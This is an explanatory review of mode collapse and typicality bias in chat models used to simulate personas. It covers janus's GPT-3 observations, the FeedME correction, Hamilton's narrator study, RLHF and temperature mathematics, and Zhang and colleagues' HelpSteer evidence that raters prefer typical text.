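# Mode collapse and typicality bias when language models generate personas

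## What it means for simulated people to be too alike

Researchers use chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to stand in for people. A survey team may ask a model to answer as a thousand imagined voters, and a software company may ask it to try out a product as a hundred imagined customers. Each simulated person has a persona, a description ranging from a few attributes to a life story. Both uses depend on the simulated people being different, but chat models often return nearly the same person, or nearly the same answer, every time. This is usually called mode collapse, which means that a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers when many would be acceptable.

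For *AI Names*, a post on a personal blog, Voss made 100 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the name of a software developer in a novel, and every reply was "Marcus Chen". Replies to other requests varied more, with the most common name for a spaceship pilot appearing 31 times in 100 and the most common for "the protagonist" 11 times. Voss tested one model and one phrasing, but *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found the same tendency in stories from 20 models in four languages. When the prompt gave no instructions about names, a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its characters on average. In the French stories, the most common name was Leo, which also leads the French civil registry, but it accounts for 16.6% of the generated characters and only 0.7% of registered births.

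Answers can collapse in the same way. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked personas played by GPT-4o questions from American opinion surveys. For 57% of the persona-question pairs they retested, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls.

### Writing personas and answering in persona

Variety can disappear at two steps. The first is writing the personas. One of the 20 personas in *More Is Not More* (2026) is Sarah Johnson, an elementary school teacher, whom the study describes at four levels of detail. An intermediate level adds a degree in education, a household income of about $78,000, two young children, a Baptist faith and moderate Democratic politics. If a model writes the personas, a researcher may end up with a hundred people much like Sarah Johnson.

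The way a researcher prompts the model affects how alike the simulated people are. Direct prompting requests one person per call, and the model has no record of earlier calls, so nothing in the prompt steers it away from a person it has already produced. List prompting requests several people in one call, so the model generates each person with the earlier ones in its context.

In the second step, the model answers as each persona, and its answers can be too alike even when the persona descriptions vary widely. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,144 personas by sampling combinations of 26 attributes rather than having a model invent them. On 17 of 131 moral questions, one of the eight models they tested still gave the same rating for every persona. They call this loss of variety across a simulated population "persona collapse."

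### Differences between personas and differences on asking again

Answers in a simulated population can vary between personas, and a single persona's answers can vary when a researcher repeats the question. Total variation combines both, so it can look right even when one of them is missing.

Suppose that 60% of real young people and 40% of real old people answer yes to a yes-or-no question. With equal numbers of each, 50% say yes overall. If personas state only whether the person is young or old, a model could produce the same total by answering yes every time for young personas and no every time for old ones. But age would then account for all of the variance in the simulated answers, compared with 4% in the real ones, and anyone who used the simulation to study age and opinion would be badly misled. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion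 in LLMs*, cite survey research that found this pattern, in which synthetic respondents matched the totals but not the variation between individuals or the relations between variables.

A persona can repeat the same answer without being faulty, since most real people would answer a question the same way ten minutes later. Repetition is a problem when the persona is a short description that fits thousands of people who disagree with each other. Jang and colleagues gave each persona six attributes (race, sex, age, education, income and party). A description like that represents a group, and a single repeated answer cannot reflect the range of answers within it. It is less clear how much a persona with a full life story should vary its answers when asked the same question again.

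A researcher who prompts each persona only once cannot distinguish differences between personas from variation among one persona's own texts. Xiao and colleagues had every persona write three self-introductions and computed an intra-class correlation, the share of the variation in linguistic features that lies between personas. For one role-play model it was 0.17, so 83% of the variation was among introductions by the same persona. The highest value was 0.51, from a model whose introductions were consistent largely because they followed a template.

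### Measuring variety, and measuring accuracy

Suppose people choose among a survey question's four options in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but every member of a simulated population chooses the first. Several measures can express the difference between the two distributions.

*Total variation distance* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Here the differences are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2, so TV is 0.6. This means 60% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answer to match the people. A TV of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means they have no overlap.

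*Entropy* measures the spread of a single distribution in bits, using the formula −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 when every answer is the same and highest when all options are equally common, which for four options gives 2 bits. The human answers have an entropy of 1.85 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, here about 3.6. Smith's essay *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, written with the help of an AI assistant, gives a larger example. Across some 37,500 requests for a random first name, five Claude models gave 1,680 different names. But a few names made up most of the replies, so the entropy was 7.1 bits, the same as for an even draw from about 137 names.

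*Collision probability*, a closely related measure, is the chance that two independent answers are the same (Σ p²). It is 0.30 for the people and 1 for the simulation. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the human one. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates what they call over-dispersion, where the model's answers vary more than people's.

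*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares two distributions by Σ p log(p/q), and the order matters. With people as p and the simulation as q, it is infinite, because people choose three options to which the simulation gives zero probability. Swapping the two gives only 1.32 bits, because the simulation's only answer is also the most common human answer.

Entropy and collision probability measure how varied the simulated answers are, while TV and KL divergence measure how far they are from the human answers. Two more simulated populations for the same question show how these measures can lead to different conclusions.

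| Population | Shares (%) | Entropy (bits) | Collision probability | TV from people | KL, people to simulation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 1.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first option | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.6 | infinite |
| Order reversed | 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 1.85 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Even split | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

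The reversed population has exactly as much variety as the people but misrepresents what they think. Rolling a four-sided die would produce the even split without any knowledge of people, yet that split cuts TV from 0.6 to 0.2. Jang and colleagues note of their own remedy that almost any added spread lowers TV when the baseline has collapsed. A fall in TV is therefore weak evidence of human-like variety unless a study also checks that the right personas give the right answers.

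A model that comes close enough to the human distribution must have nearly the human amount of variety. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in collision probability between the target and the model is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, measured with natural logarithms. The reversed population shows that a model can have the human amount of variety without being close to the human distribution.

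Free text has no fixed options to count, so researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The semantic diversity score is one minus the average pairwise similarity of the outputs' embeddings, expressed as a percentage. If the average similarity is 0.9, the score is 10%. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses such scores for poems, stories and jokes. The score doesn't compare the outputs with a human reference, so a hundred unrelated biographies of implausible people would score very high.

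Coverage is the share of a reference space, often that of real respondents, that the simulated population reaches. Xiao and colleagues treat each respondent's 44 answers to a personality questionnaire as a point in space and draw a sphere around it that extends to one of that person's nearest neighbours among the other respondents. Coverage is then the fraction of these spheres that contain at least one simulated person. It can also make a population look more varied than it is. In an illustration by the same researchers, points along a single line reach 89% of the spheres. But coverage can reveal a failure that entropy cannot. The role-play model with the 0.17 correlation used more of the answer scale than people did but reached only 6% of the spheres.

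Prompts that ask for diversity can have a milder version of this effect. When Smith told the models to imagine drawing evenly from all cultures and periods, the number of distinct names more than doubled, and the typical names changed from Marcus and Emma to Eberhard, Saoirse and Ekundayo. Smith interpreted this as one bias replacing another.

### Where the phrase comes from

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on image generators, particularly generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each trains against the other. The first network can do well by producing only a few convincing kinds of image and leaving out most of what was in the training set. A mode is a peak in a distribution, and such a generator has collapsed onto a few peaks. Xiao and colleagues distinguish persona collapse from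 mode collapse in GANs. A GAN has one target distribution to reproduce, whereas a model given a thousand personas receives a thousand different prompts, yet the differences disappear from its output.

Mode collapse differs from "model collapse", which occurs when developers train a model on text or images that earlier models generated. Rare cases drop out of the data, and after several rounds the tails of the original distribution are gone. Mode collapse requires no such loop and can appear in a single model as soon as it is released. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* attributes the persistence of mode collapse partly to the fact that each output looks good on its own, while the loss of variety shows only across many outputs.

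### How developers make a chat model, and how it produces text

A chat model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. Given the text so far, the base model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A base model continues a document, so it does not reliably answer a question or follow a request to play a person.

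Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. SFT raises the probability of the tokens in those examples. With enough examples from a varied population, it moves the model towards that population's proportions, so imitation doesn't necessarily make the output less varied.

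Preference optimization usually follows, and its raw material is comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these comparisons. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other: a gap of 0 means half the time, and a gap of 1 means about 73% of the time. They then adjust the chat model to maximize

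average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model).

The second term, the KL penalty, keeps the tuned model close to a reference model, usually the model after SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, training could drift towards odd text that happens to score well on an imperfect reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answers more probable relative to the reference model. Some developers then add reinforcement learning. The open model OLMo-2, for example, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

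The penalty does not guarantee variety. The best solution to the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference model gives the four survey options their human shares of 40/30/20/10, and the reward model scores the first option one point above the others. With β at 1, the first option rises from 40% to 64%. With β at 0.1, it rises above 99.9%. This can happen because of the direction in which the divergence is taken. A model that always gives the first option has a KL divergence of only 0.92 in natural logarithms (the 1.32 bits from before). At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty is less than a tenth of a point, while the average reward rises by 0.6. If all four options had the same reward, the reference shares would not change. Reversing the direction may not help, since Skobelev and colleagues cite theoretical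 work in which common reward structures led to concentrated solutions with the divergence taken either way.

A user of a finished model can also change the sampling temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature before computing the probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. For the 40/30/20/10 question, a temperature of 2 gives roughly 33/28/23/16, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 53/30/13/3. Raising the temperature adds spread, but it favours unlikely tokens whether or not they make sense.

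Raising the temperature does little to correct a badly collapsed distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to draw answers in stated proportions, the gap between the top two logits exceeded 14 on some tasks, or odds of more than a million to one. They calculated that recovering a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would require a temperature of about 17. The interface allows at most 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

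## First observations in instruction-tuned GPT-3 models

In 2022 anyone with an OpenAI account could send the same prompt to davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and to versions that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The interface also showed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so users could see how strongly a model favoured one continuation. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a blog post from September 2022, describes a user asking the models for a random number. The base model's answers varied, while a tuned model at the same temperature almost always answered 63, and most of its other answers were 66. When the prompt was worded differently, a different number became the most common answer.

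*Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022) compares davinci with the tuned model text-davinci-002. Its author, who writes under the name janus, was a researcher at Conjecture, an AI safety startup. Janus collected striking examples but did not use a fixed set of prompts or count how often each effect occurred.

### Random numbers, stock answers and attractors

janus prompted davinci and text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100 and read the next-token probabilities directly. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. When the prompt was reworded, its most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%, compared with about 1% in an even draw.

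People are poor at inventing random numbers, so a model that imitates a person might be biased too. To rule out this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which someone only reports the roll of a fair die. Text-davinci-002 then favoured the highest number. A commenter who tried a six-sided die found that the model gave six a probability of more than 73%, compared with 17% for a fair die. When the prompt looked like a Python session, text-davinci-002 spread its numbers fairly evenly, and more evenly than davinci, though the effect weakened when janus put the same code into a chat. The tuned model could therefore still produce varied numbers, but it did not do so in response to ordinary questions.

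The second kind of evidence was stock answers. When janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the replies were nearly identical and explained that the question has no one answer. Many of their tokens had a probability above 99%. However, the post made the stock answer look more common than it was. One reader guessed from the post that it would come up about 90% of the time, but a commenter who reran the question found that 36% of the probability went to replies starting with "There", which usually led to the stock answer. Another 38% went to replies starting with "Yes", and 12% to "Bugs are real."

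Janus first suspected that the model had learned a cautious template for controversial questions from its tuning data. But the model also repeated itself when janus asked for stories in the style of the forum 4chan about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. The narrator kept leaving just as the plot began, and restarting from a slightly later line led to much the same ending. OpenAI's tuning data probably contained few stories like this, so a memorized template could hardly explain the repetition.

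Janus used the word "attractor" for an outcome that the text returns to after it is disturbed. In one test, janus edited the stock answer about bugs partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. After a small edit, the reply fit the new words but returned to almost the same ending. A larger edit said that some people believe in bugs because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", and the last sentence of the reply still matched the original word for word. Further edits eventually produced a reply saying that bugs are probably real, but the model still gave nearly every token in it a high probability. Janus found no such attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

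Not every prompt caused mode collapse. The most likely to do so were questions, instructions, and prompts whose wording the model could copy into its reply. Janus could sometimes avoid the collapse by including clearly different examples in the prompt. Researchers who ask a chat model to invent people usually use an instruction, which is one of the formats most likely to cause collapse.

### Why a higher temperature did not help

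Some readers suggested that tuning had merely lowered the model's effective temperature, in which case raising the temperature setting should reverse the effect. Janus tested this on the question about bugs. The replies changed little at a temperature of 1.4. At 1.9 they still followed the stock answer at first, but soon became nonsense.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the most likely token has a probability of 99%, one sensible alternative has 0.9%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1%.

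| Temperature | Favourite | Sensible alternative | All nonsense together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| 1.9 | 32% | 3% | 66% |

The most likely token loses probability, but nearly all of that probability goes to nonsensical tokens. A long reply requires sampling hundreds of tokens this way, and one bad token can derail the rest. The Conjecture post also considers removing very likely tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the others. This would damage ordinary text, because the second half of a word is often nearly certain for good reason. Software would need some understanding of the text to identify which near-certain tokens to remove.

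### The correction, and what FeedME was

The original title of janus's post ended with "due to RLHF", an assumption nobody corrected for months. After publication, several sources told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Janus shortened the title and added a correction at the top, but left the observations unchanged.

In late November 2022, OpenAI published documentation of the actual method, which it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account, and identifies the next version, text-davinci-003, as a true RLHF model. The models' similar names caused much of the confusion.

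| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| davinci | Text prediction only (original GPT-3) |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model for the two models below |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF |

The correction rules out reinforcement learning as the only cause of collapse. Human ratings could still contribute, because FeedME used them to choose its training examples. Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and raters give full marks to half of the first kind and a tenth of each of the others. The first kind then makes up 77% of the answers with full marks. If a new model imitates those answers perfectly and raters filter its output in the same way, the share rises to 94%. The output narrows even though each model only imitates its examples, because the raters' choices make those examples less varied.

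FeedME could also have passed on mode collapse from other models. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a commenter that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had collapsed under RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up the collapse by training on their samples. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because the company had not disclosed how it trained those models.

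Janus's comparison had another weakness. OpenAI had not made text-davinci-002 from davinci, so some of the difference between them could in principle come from pretraining. But Janus noticed that code-davinci-002 usually gave random-number distributions very similar to davinci's, which makes pretraining an unlikely explanation for those results.

### Wedding parties

The Conjecture post also repeats an account from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, of a GPT model that did go through reinforcement learning. The model had accidentally been trained too far against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Its stories then ended at a wedding party, whatever the opening. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

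The wedding anecdote is second-hand, no outputs were published, and the team tried only openings from a collection of fiction. It is consistent with the RLHF objective, because if the reward model scores weddings above everything else and the KL penalty is weak, the best policy is to reach a wedding from any starting point. One commenter suspected that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and happened to score weddings with the most confidence. The reward was an automatic score for cheerfulness, so the anecdote is weak evidence about models trained on raters' comparisons of answers.

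Janus saw a difference in scale between the two cases. Text-davinci-002 had separate attractors for different prompts, while in the other case every story ended up at a wedding party. Janus suggested that a model might first acquire many small attractors, which merge as training continues. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

### The dispute over RLHF

In 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested whether RLHF causes more collapse than other kinds of tuning. It compared the entropy of the next token from code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on four prompts requesting random numbers. Two of the prompts came from janus, and two new ones imitated a command line.

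The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the RLHF model. Across the four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. In an early version of the comparison, davinci had the lowest entropy on a further prompt, but commenters pointed out that davinci was the wrong base model, which weakened this result. The interface also showed only some token probabilities, so several entropy values were ranges.

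The same post reports ten attempts at rerunning the story about LaMDA's lawyer on davinci, a base model. The narrator left in six, the text fell into a loop in three, and neither happened in the other. So the ending that had made janus suspicious was also the one davinci most often produced. But the test used a temperature of 0.3, which concentrates any model's output, so it can't establish that davinci would repeat itself as much at a temperature of 1.

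There was also a theoretical argument that RLHF should keep the tuned model's entropy close to that of its starting point, because RLHF includes a KL penalty and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. But the post concedes that the resulting bound may be too loose to matter in practice, and the earlier four-option example shows that the penalty gives little protection when β is small. The post also acknowledges contrary evidence from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, where the RLHF model was less well calibrated than the base model and concentrated its probability on fewer answers.

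A reader's informal check of text-davinci-003, in the comments on janus's original post, was similarly inconclusive. The random numbers from text-davinci-003 looked much more like davinci's than like text-davinci-002's. But when the reader asked for the roll of a die, the model gave almost no probability to any number from one to six and more to "X" or a blank, so the prompt was no longer testing the same thing.

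The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that anyone who asked text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT for more than a few poems could see the collapse. Both models produced rhyming verse even when instructed not to, along with text stating that they had followed the instruction. Gwern spent an evening trying to generate Japanese waka, a short unrhymed form, and got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and switched forms. Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied and text-davinci-003 as the least.

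Gwern argued that the disagreement arose because next-token entropy is the wrong measure. Stories can unfold differently and still end in the same wedding. Likewise, a model could begin a biography with any of ten equally likely phrases, which gives the first token an entropy of 3.3 bits, and still describe the same schoolteacher every time. Gwern proposed comparing whole texts by their embeddings. The post's author had already tried this and given up because the embeddings placed similar completions far apart. Gwern's evidence was one person's impression of an uncounted set of poems, so the exchange ended without a test that both sides accepted.

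### The argument that collapse is intended

A commenter on janus's original post argued that OpenAI wanted much of this behaviour. In the commenter's view, a tuned model should do what the user asks as well as it can, and need not sample from possible worlds. If it assigns a claim 80% probability, it should always reply "Probably" rather than "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" the other 20%. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as when a user wants several drafts to choose from, and doubted that text-davinci-002 was good enough to say "Probably" at the right times.

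The argument doesn't hold for a simulated population. "Yes" may be the best single guess for a persona described only as a young voter, but if the model gives that answer for a thousand such personas, the simulated electorate is unanimous. Answering "probably" doesn't help, because respondents have to pick an option on the form. The argument does hold if a researcher asks what share of young voters would say yes, since that question has one best answer. A model asked to simulate the voters themselves also has to reproduce the spread of their answers.

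The same commenter explained why RLHF has trouble teaching a model to spread its answers. The reward model scores one reply to one prompt, without information about the model's other replies. Equally good random numbers, such as 97 and 12, should earn the same reward, but learned scores are never exactly equal. With β at 0.1, an accidental advantage of 0.3 points multiplies the odds of an answer by about 20. The commenter thought training could still produce a sensible random strategy, but might need orders of magnitude more ratings.

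Two other commenters linked the collapse to the loss of different speakers. They described a base model as a mixture of many possible writers, one of whom is drawn for each new text. Ratings on a single scale of quality favour one kind of writer, and training then discards the rest. Gwern suggested labelling the training data with each rater's identity, so that a user could later ask for the answer of an invented rater 101, then 102, and get a new opinion each time. This would use a persona to recover variety, but nobody in the discussion tried it.

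### Stories by different implied authors

Literary theorists distinguish the person who wrote a text from its implied author, the figure a reader infers from the writing. In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) tested whether tuned models could still produce many implied authors when prompted to.

The prompts varied the author's education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, along with the audience and the type of story. One read: "You are a white American person. Write a 250 word folktale." With two ways of phrasing the request, this made 1,458 combinations. Three OpenAI models each wrote one story per combination, for a total of 4,374 stories. The oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, had only instruction tuning. The second was text-davinci-003, and the third was gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had tuned further for conversation and used in the free version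 of ChatGPT.

Hamilton then ran software that groups texts with similar vocabulary into topics. It found no coherent topic for most stories from the two older models. The stories from gpt-3.5-turbo formed many more topics, some very specific, such as one with the keywords "kofi, tree, village, man". These topics appeared across all the demographic descriptions, and the names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred whoever the author was supposed to be. Hamilton concluded that the newest model barely adjusted its stories to the requested author, and warned social scientists against using it to represent particular groups.

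The recurring names and plots are better evidence of mode collapse than the number of topics. Software can find more topics because stories repeat each other, but also because a newer model writes more coherent stories that stay on subject. The older models' stories may have failed to form topics partly because they rambled. Hamilton had no stories by real people from these groups for comparison, so the study can't establish how much the implied authors should have differed. It also used only one story per prompt and model, so it didn't measure the variation within each persona.

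Hamilton writes in the abstract that collapse increased with each version of GPT-3, but the clear difference is between gpt-3.5-turbo and the two earlier models. Text-davinci-003 had been trained with RLHF, yet it still resembled the earlier model that had not. This suggests that RLHF alone does not explain the collapse, although gwern had found text-davinci-003 hopelessly narrow in poetry. Hamilton suspected "overalignment" but did not include a base model and could not vary the training.

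These comparisons are good evidence that some tuned models concentrate their output in response to prompts where a base model does not, and Hamilton's stories extend the finding to personas. But they can't identify the cause, because OpenAI's models differed in several ways at once, including pretraining, tuning data and method, and the company disclosed few details. OpenAI also withdrew code-davinci-002, the proper baseline, in 2023. Identifying a cause requires comparing models that differ in only one stage of training, which later studies did with open models. Others have looked for the cause in the data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), which counts Hamilton's paper among the first observations of mode collapse in language models, traces one recurring story back to the training texts. To its authors' knowledge, no earlier study had done this.

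## The theory that raters prefer typical text, and the rating data behind it

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed that mode collapse starts with the ratings developers use in preference optimization. They argue that raters tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts, a tendency they call typicality bias. Earlier explanations mostly focused on algorithms. Some researchers argued that a single reward model cannot represent people with different tastes, and others that the RLHF objective amplifies majority answers. Zhang and colleagues accept that such problems exist, but argue that fixing them would not be enough, because even a reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce the raters' bias.

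The theory is relevant to simulated people because a request to invent someone usually has no best answer. A schoolteacher from Ohio and a welder from Idaho are equally good replies to a request for a random American adult. If raters slightly prefer the schoolteacher because she seems more familiar, training could amplify that preference until the model writes almost nothing but schoolteachers.

### Why raters might prefer familiar text

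Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on four ideas from cognitive psychology:

- Mere exposure: people tend to like things more after encountering them often.
- Processing fluency: text that is easy to process seems truer and better.
- Availability: content that comes to mind easily seems more likely, and people like it more.
- Schema congruity: people accept information that fits their expectations with less critical thought.

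These ideas make a bias towards typical text plausible, but they don't show how strongly it affects people rating chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore express the bias as an equation and estimate its strength from rating data.

### The reward equation

The equation needs a number for how typical a text is. Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives the text, which is higher for the kinds of text that people often write. The reward for answer y to prompt x is then

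r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how well the answer does the task, π_ref(y | x) is the base model's probability for the answer, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε is noise. If α is 0, typicality has no effect.

Reward gaps predict raters' choices, so when two answers are equally good, the odds that raters choose the more likely one equal the ratio of the two answers' probabilities raised to the power α. If the base model assigns the schoolteacher four times the probability of the welder, raters prefer the schoolteacher by 2 to 1 when α is 0.5 and by 4 to 1 when α is 1.

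The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared. Real reward models also make errors that vary from answer to answer, and these remain in the comparison.

### How a slight preference becomes collapse

The best solution to the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Substituting the reward equation gives

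π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β) × exp(α log π_ref(y | x)/β) × exp(ε(x)/β).

The last factor is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The factor before it equals π_ref(y | x) raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 increases the ratio of larger probabilities to smaller ones. If one answer is twice as likely as another under the base model, it becomes 4 times as likely when γ is 2 and 32 times as likely when γ is 5.

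When several answers are equally good, the factor with r_true is the same for all of them, so only π_ref^γ separates them and typicality breaks the tie. The table applies this to four equally good personas that a base model would write 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time.

| γ | Bias α | Shares after training (%) | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 3.6 |
| 2 | Equal to β | 53 / 30 / 13 / 3 | 2.9 |
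| 5 | 4 times β | 79 / 19 / 2 / 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 10 times β | 96 / 4 / 0.05 / 0 | 1.2 |

In a simulated population of 1,000, the rarest persona would fall from 100 people to 33 when γ is 2, and to fewer than one on average when γ is 5. As γ grows without limit, only the base model's most likely persona remains.

The sharpening depends on the ratio of α to β, so even a weak bias has a large effect if the KL penalty is also weak. Collecting more ratings would reduce random error in the reward model but would not remove the bias, because a preference that raters share does not average out. Skobelev and colleagues likewise expect typicality bias and related mechanisms to persist as preference data grows.

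### Other ways to break a tie

Zhang and colleagues say that the answers need only be approximately equal in quality. How close they must be depends on β, because training also divides differences in true reward by β. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, γ is 5. The 30% persona would then become as likely as the 40% persona if its true reward were only 0.14 higher. Unbiased raters would prefer a persona with that advantage about 54% of the time. If the advantage were larger, the model would collapse onto the less typical persona.

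Collapse alone is weak evidence of typicality bias because an accidental error in the reward model can also cause it, and GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute it to the training objective itself. The typicality theory predicts more specifically that, among equally good answers, the model will collapse to the one that was already most likely under the base model.

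The derivation also uses π_ref both as the measure of typicality and as the reference model in the KL penalty. In practice the penalty usually refers to the model after SFT. If the two models differ, the solution becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × π_base(y | x)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

The bias still favours text that is likely under the base model, but the result is no longer a sharpened version of the base model's distribution. If SFT has made an unusual persona common, that persona keeps its advantage and may still be the most likely output.

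### The HelpSteer test

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the true reward and helpfulness as the reward that training would use. They formed 6,874 pairs from the training data, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings.

They then computed each response's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. A logistic regression used the difference between two responses' averages to predict which was rated more helpful. The coefficient on this difference, which estimates α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. If α were zero, estimates this far from zero would be very unlikely (p < 10⁻¹⁴).

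When one response was one standard deviation more typical than the other, the odds that it had the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1 under Llama and 1.47 to 1 under GLM. That is a chance of about 59%, compared with 50% if typicality made no difference. The paper also reports an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, which is larger because it covers a change of two standard deviations, from a response that is one standard deviation less typical than the alternative to one that is one standard deviation more typical.

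Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds ratios rose to 1.80 and 1.83. The odds ratios could rise while α fell because they also depend on how far apart the responses are in likelihood. The figures imply that the difference in log-likelihood has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats per token among the matched pairs and about 1.3 among all pairs. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, and a gap of 0.6 nats means one response's tokens are typically 1.8 times as likely.) Responses that differ in correctness therefore tend to differ more in likelihood, which suggests that likelihood is partly a measure of quality.

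### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also examined four other preference datasets. People compared summaries in OpenAI's TL;DR dataset and rated responses in HelpSteer2. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and Skywork Preference has a mix of sources. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so they could not repeat the regression. Instead, they sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the preferred response was also the more likely one under five base models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

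The preferred response was the one the base model gave a higher probability 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This consistency is evidence that the HelpSteer result was not peculiar to one dataset or base model. But the test doesn't control for quality. If better answers are usually more coherent, and base models give coherent text a higher probability, the rate would exceed 50% even if no rater had a typicality bias.

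Larger base models generally had higher rates. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a stronger effect, but the test cannot rule out that larger models are better at distinguishing good writing from bad.

GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, so the result from that dataset is not evidence about human psychology. Model raters may also favor predictable text more than people do. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites an earlier study in which model judges scored text that was easy for them to predict higher than human raters did. Training on such ratings could still pass the preference on to a new model, but the preference would come from another model's training.

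The version Zhang and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2026 describes typicality bias as pervasive across "all human preference data". The public version omits "all", which fits the evidence better because none of these datasets was built to collect opinions about personas.

### Equal correctness is not equal quality

The main difficulty with the HelpSteer test is that equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clearer, better organized or closer to what the user wanted. Raters have good reason to find that answer more helpful, and a base model may also assign it a higher probability because it is fluent and coherent. A justified preference would then appear as typicality bias in the regression. HelpSteer also has ratings for coherence, so the test could have matched answers on that too.

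Zhang, Yu and colleagues write in a blog post about their paper that annotators prefer familiar text over "equally valid but less typical alternatives". The HelpSteer pairs support a narrower claim, because the researchers matched them only on correctness.

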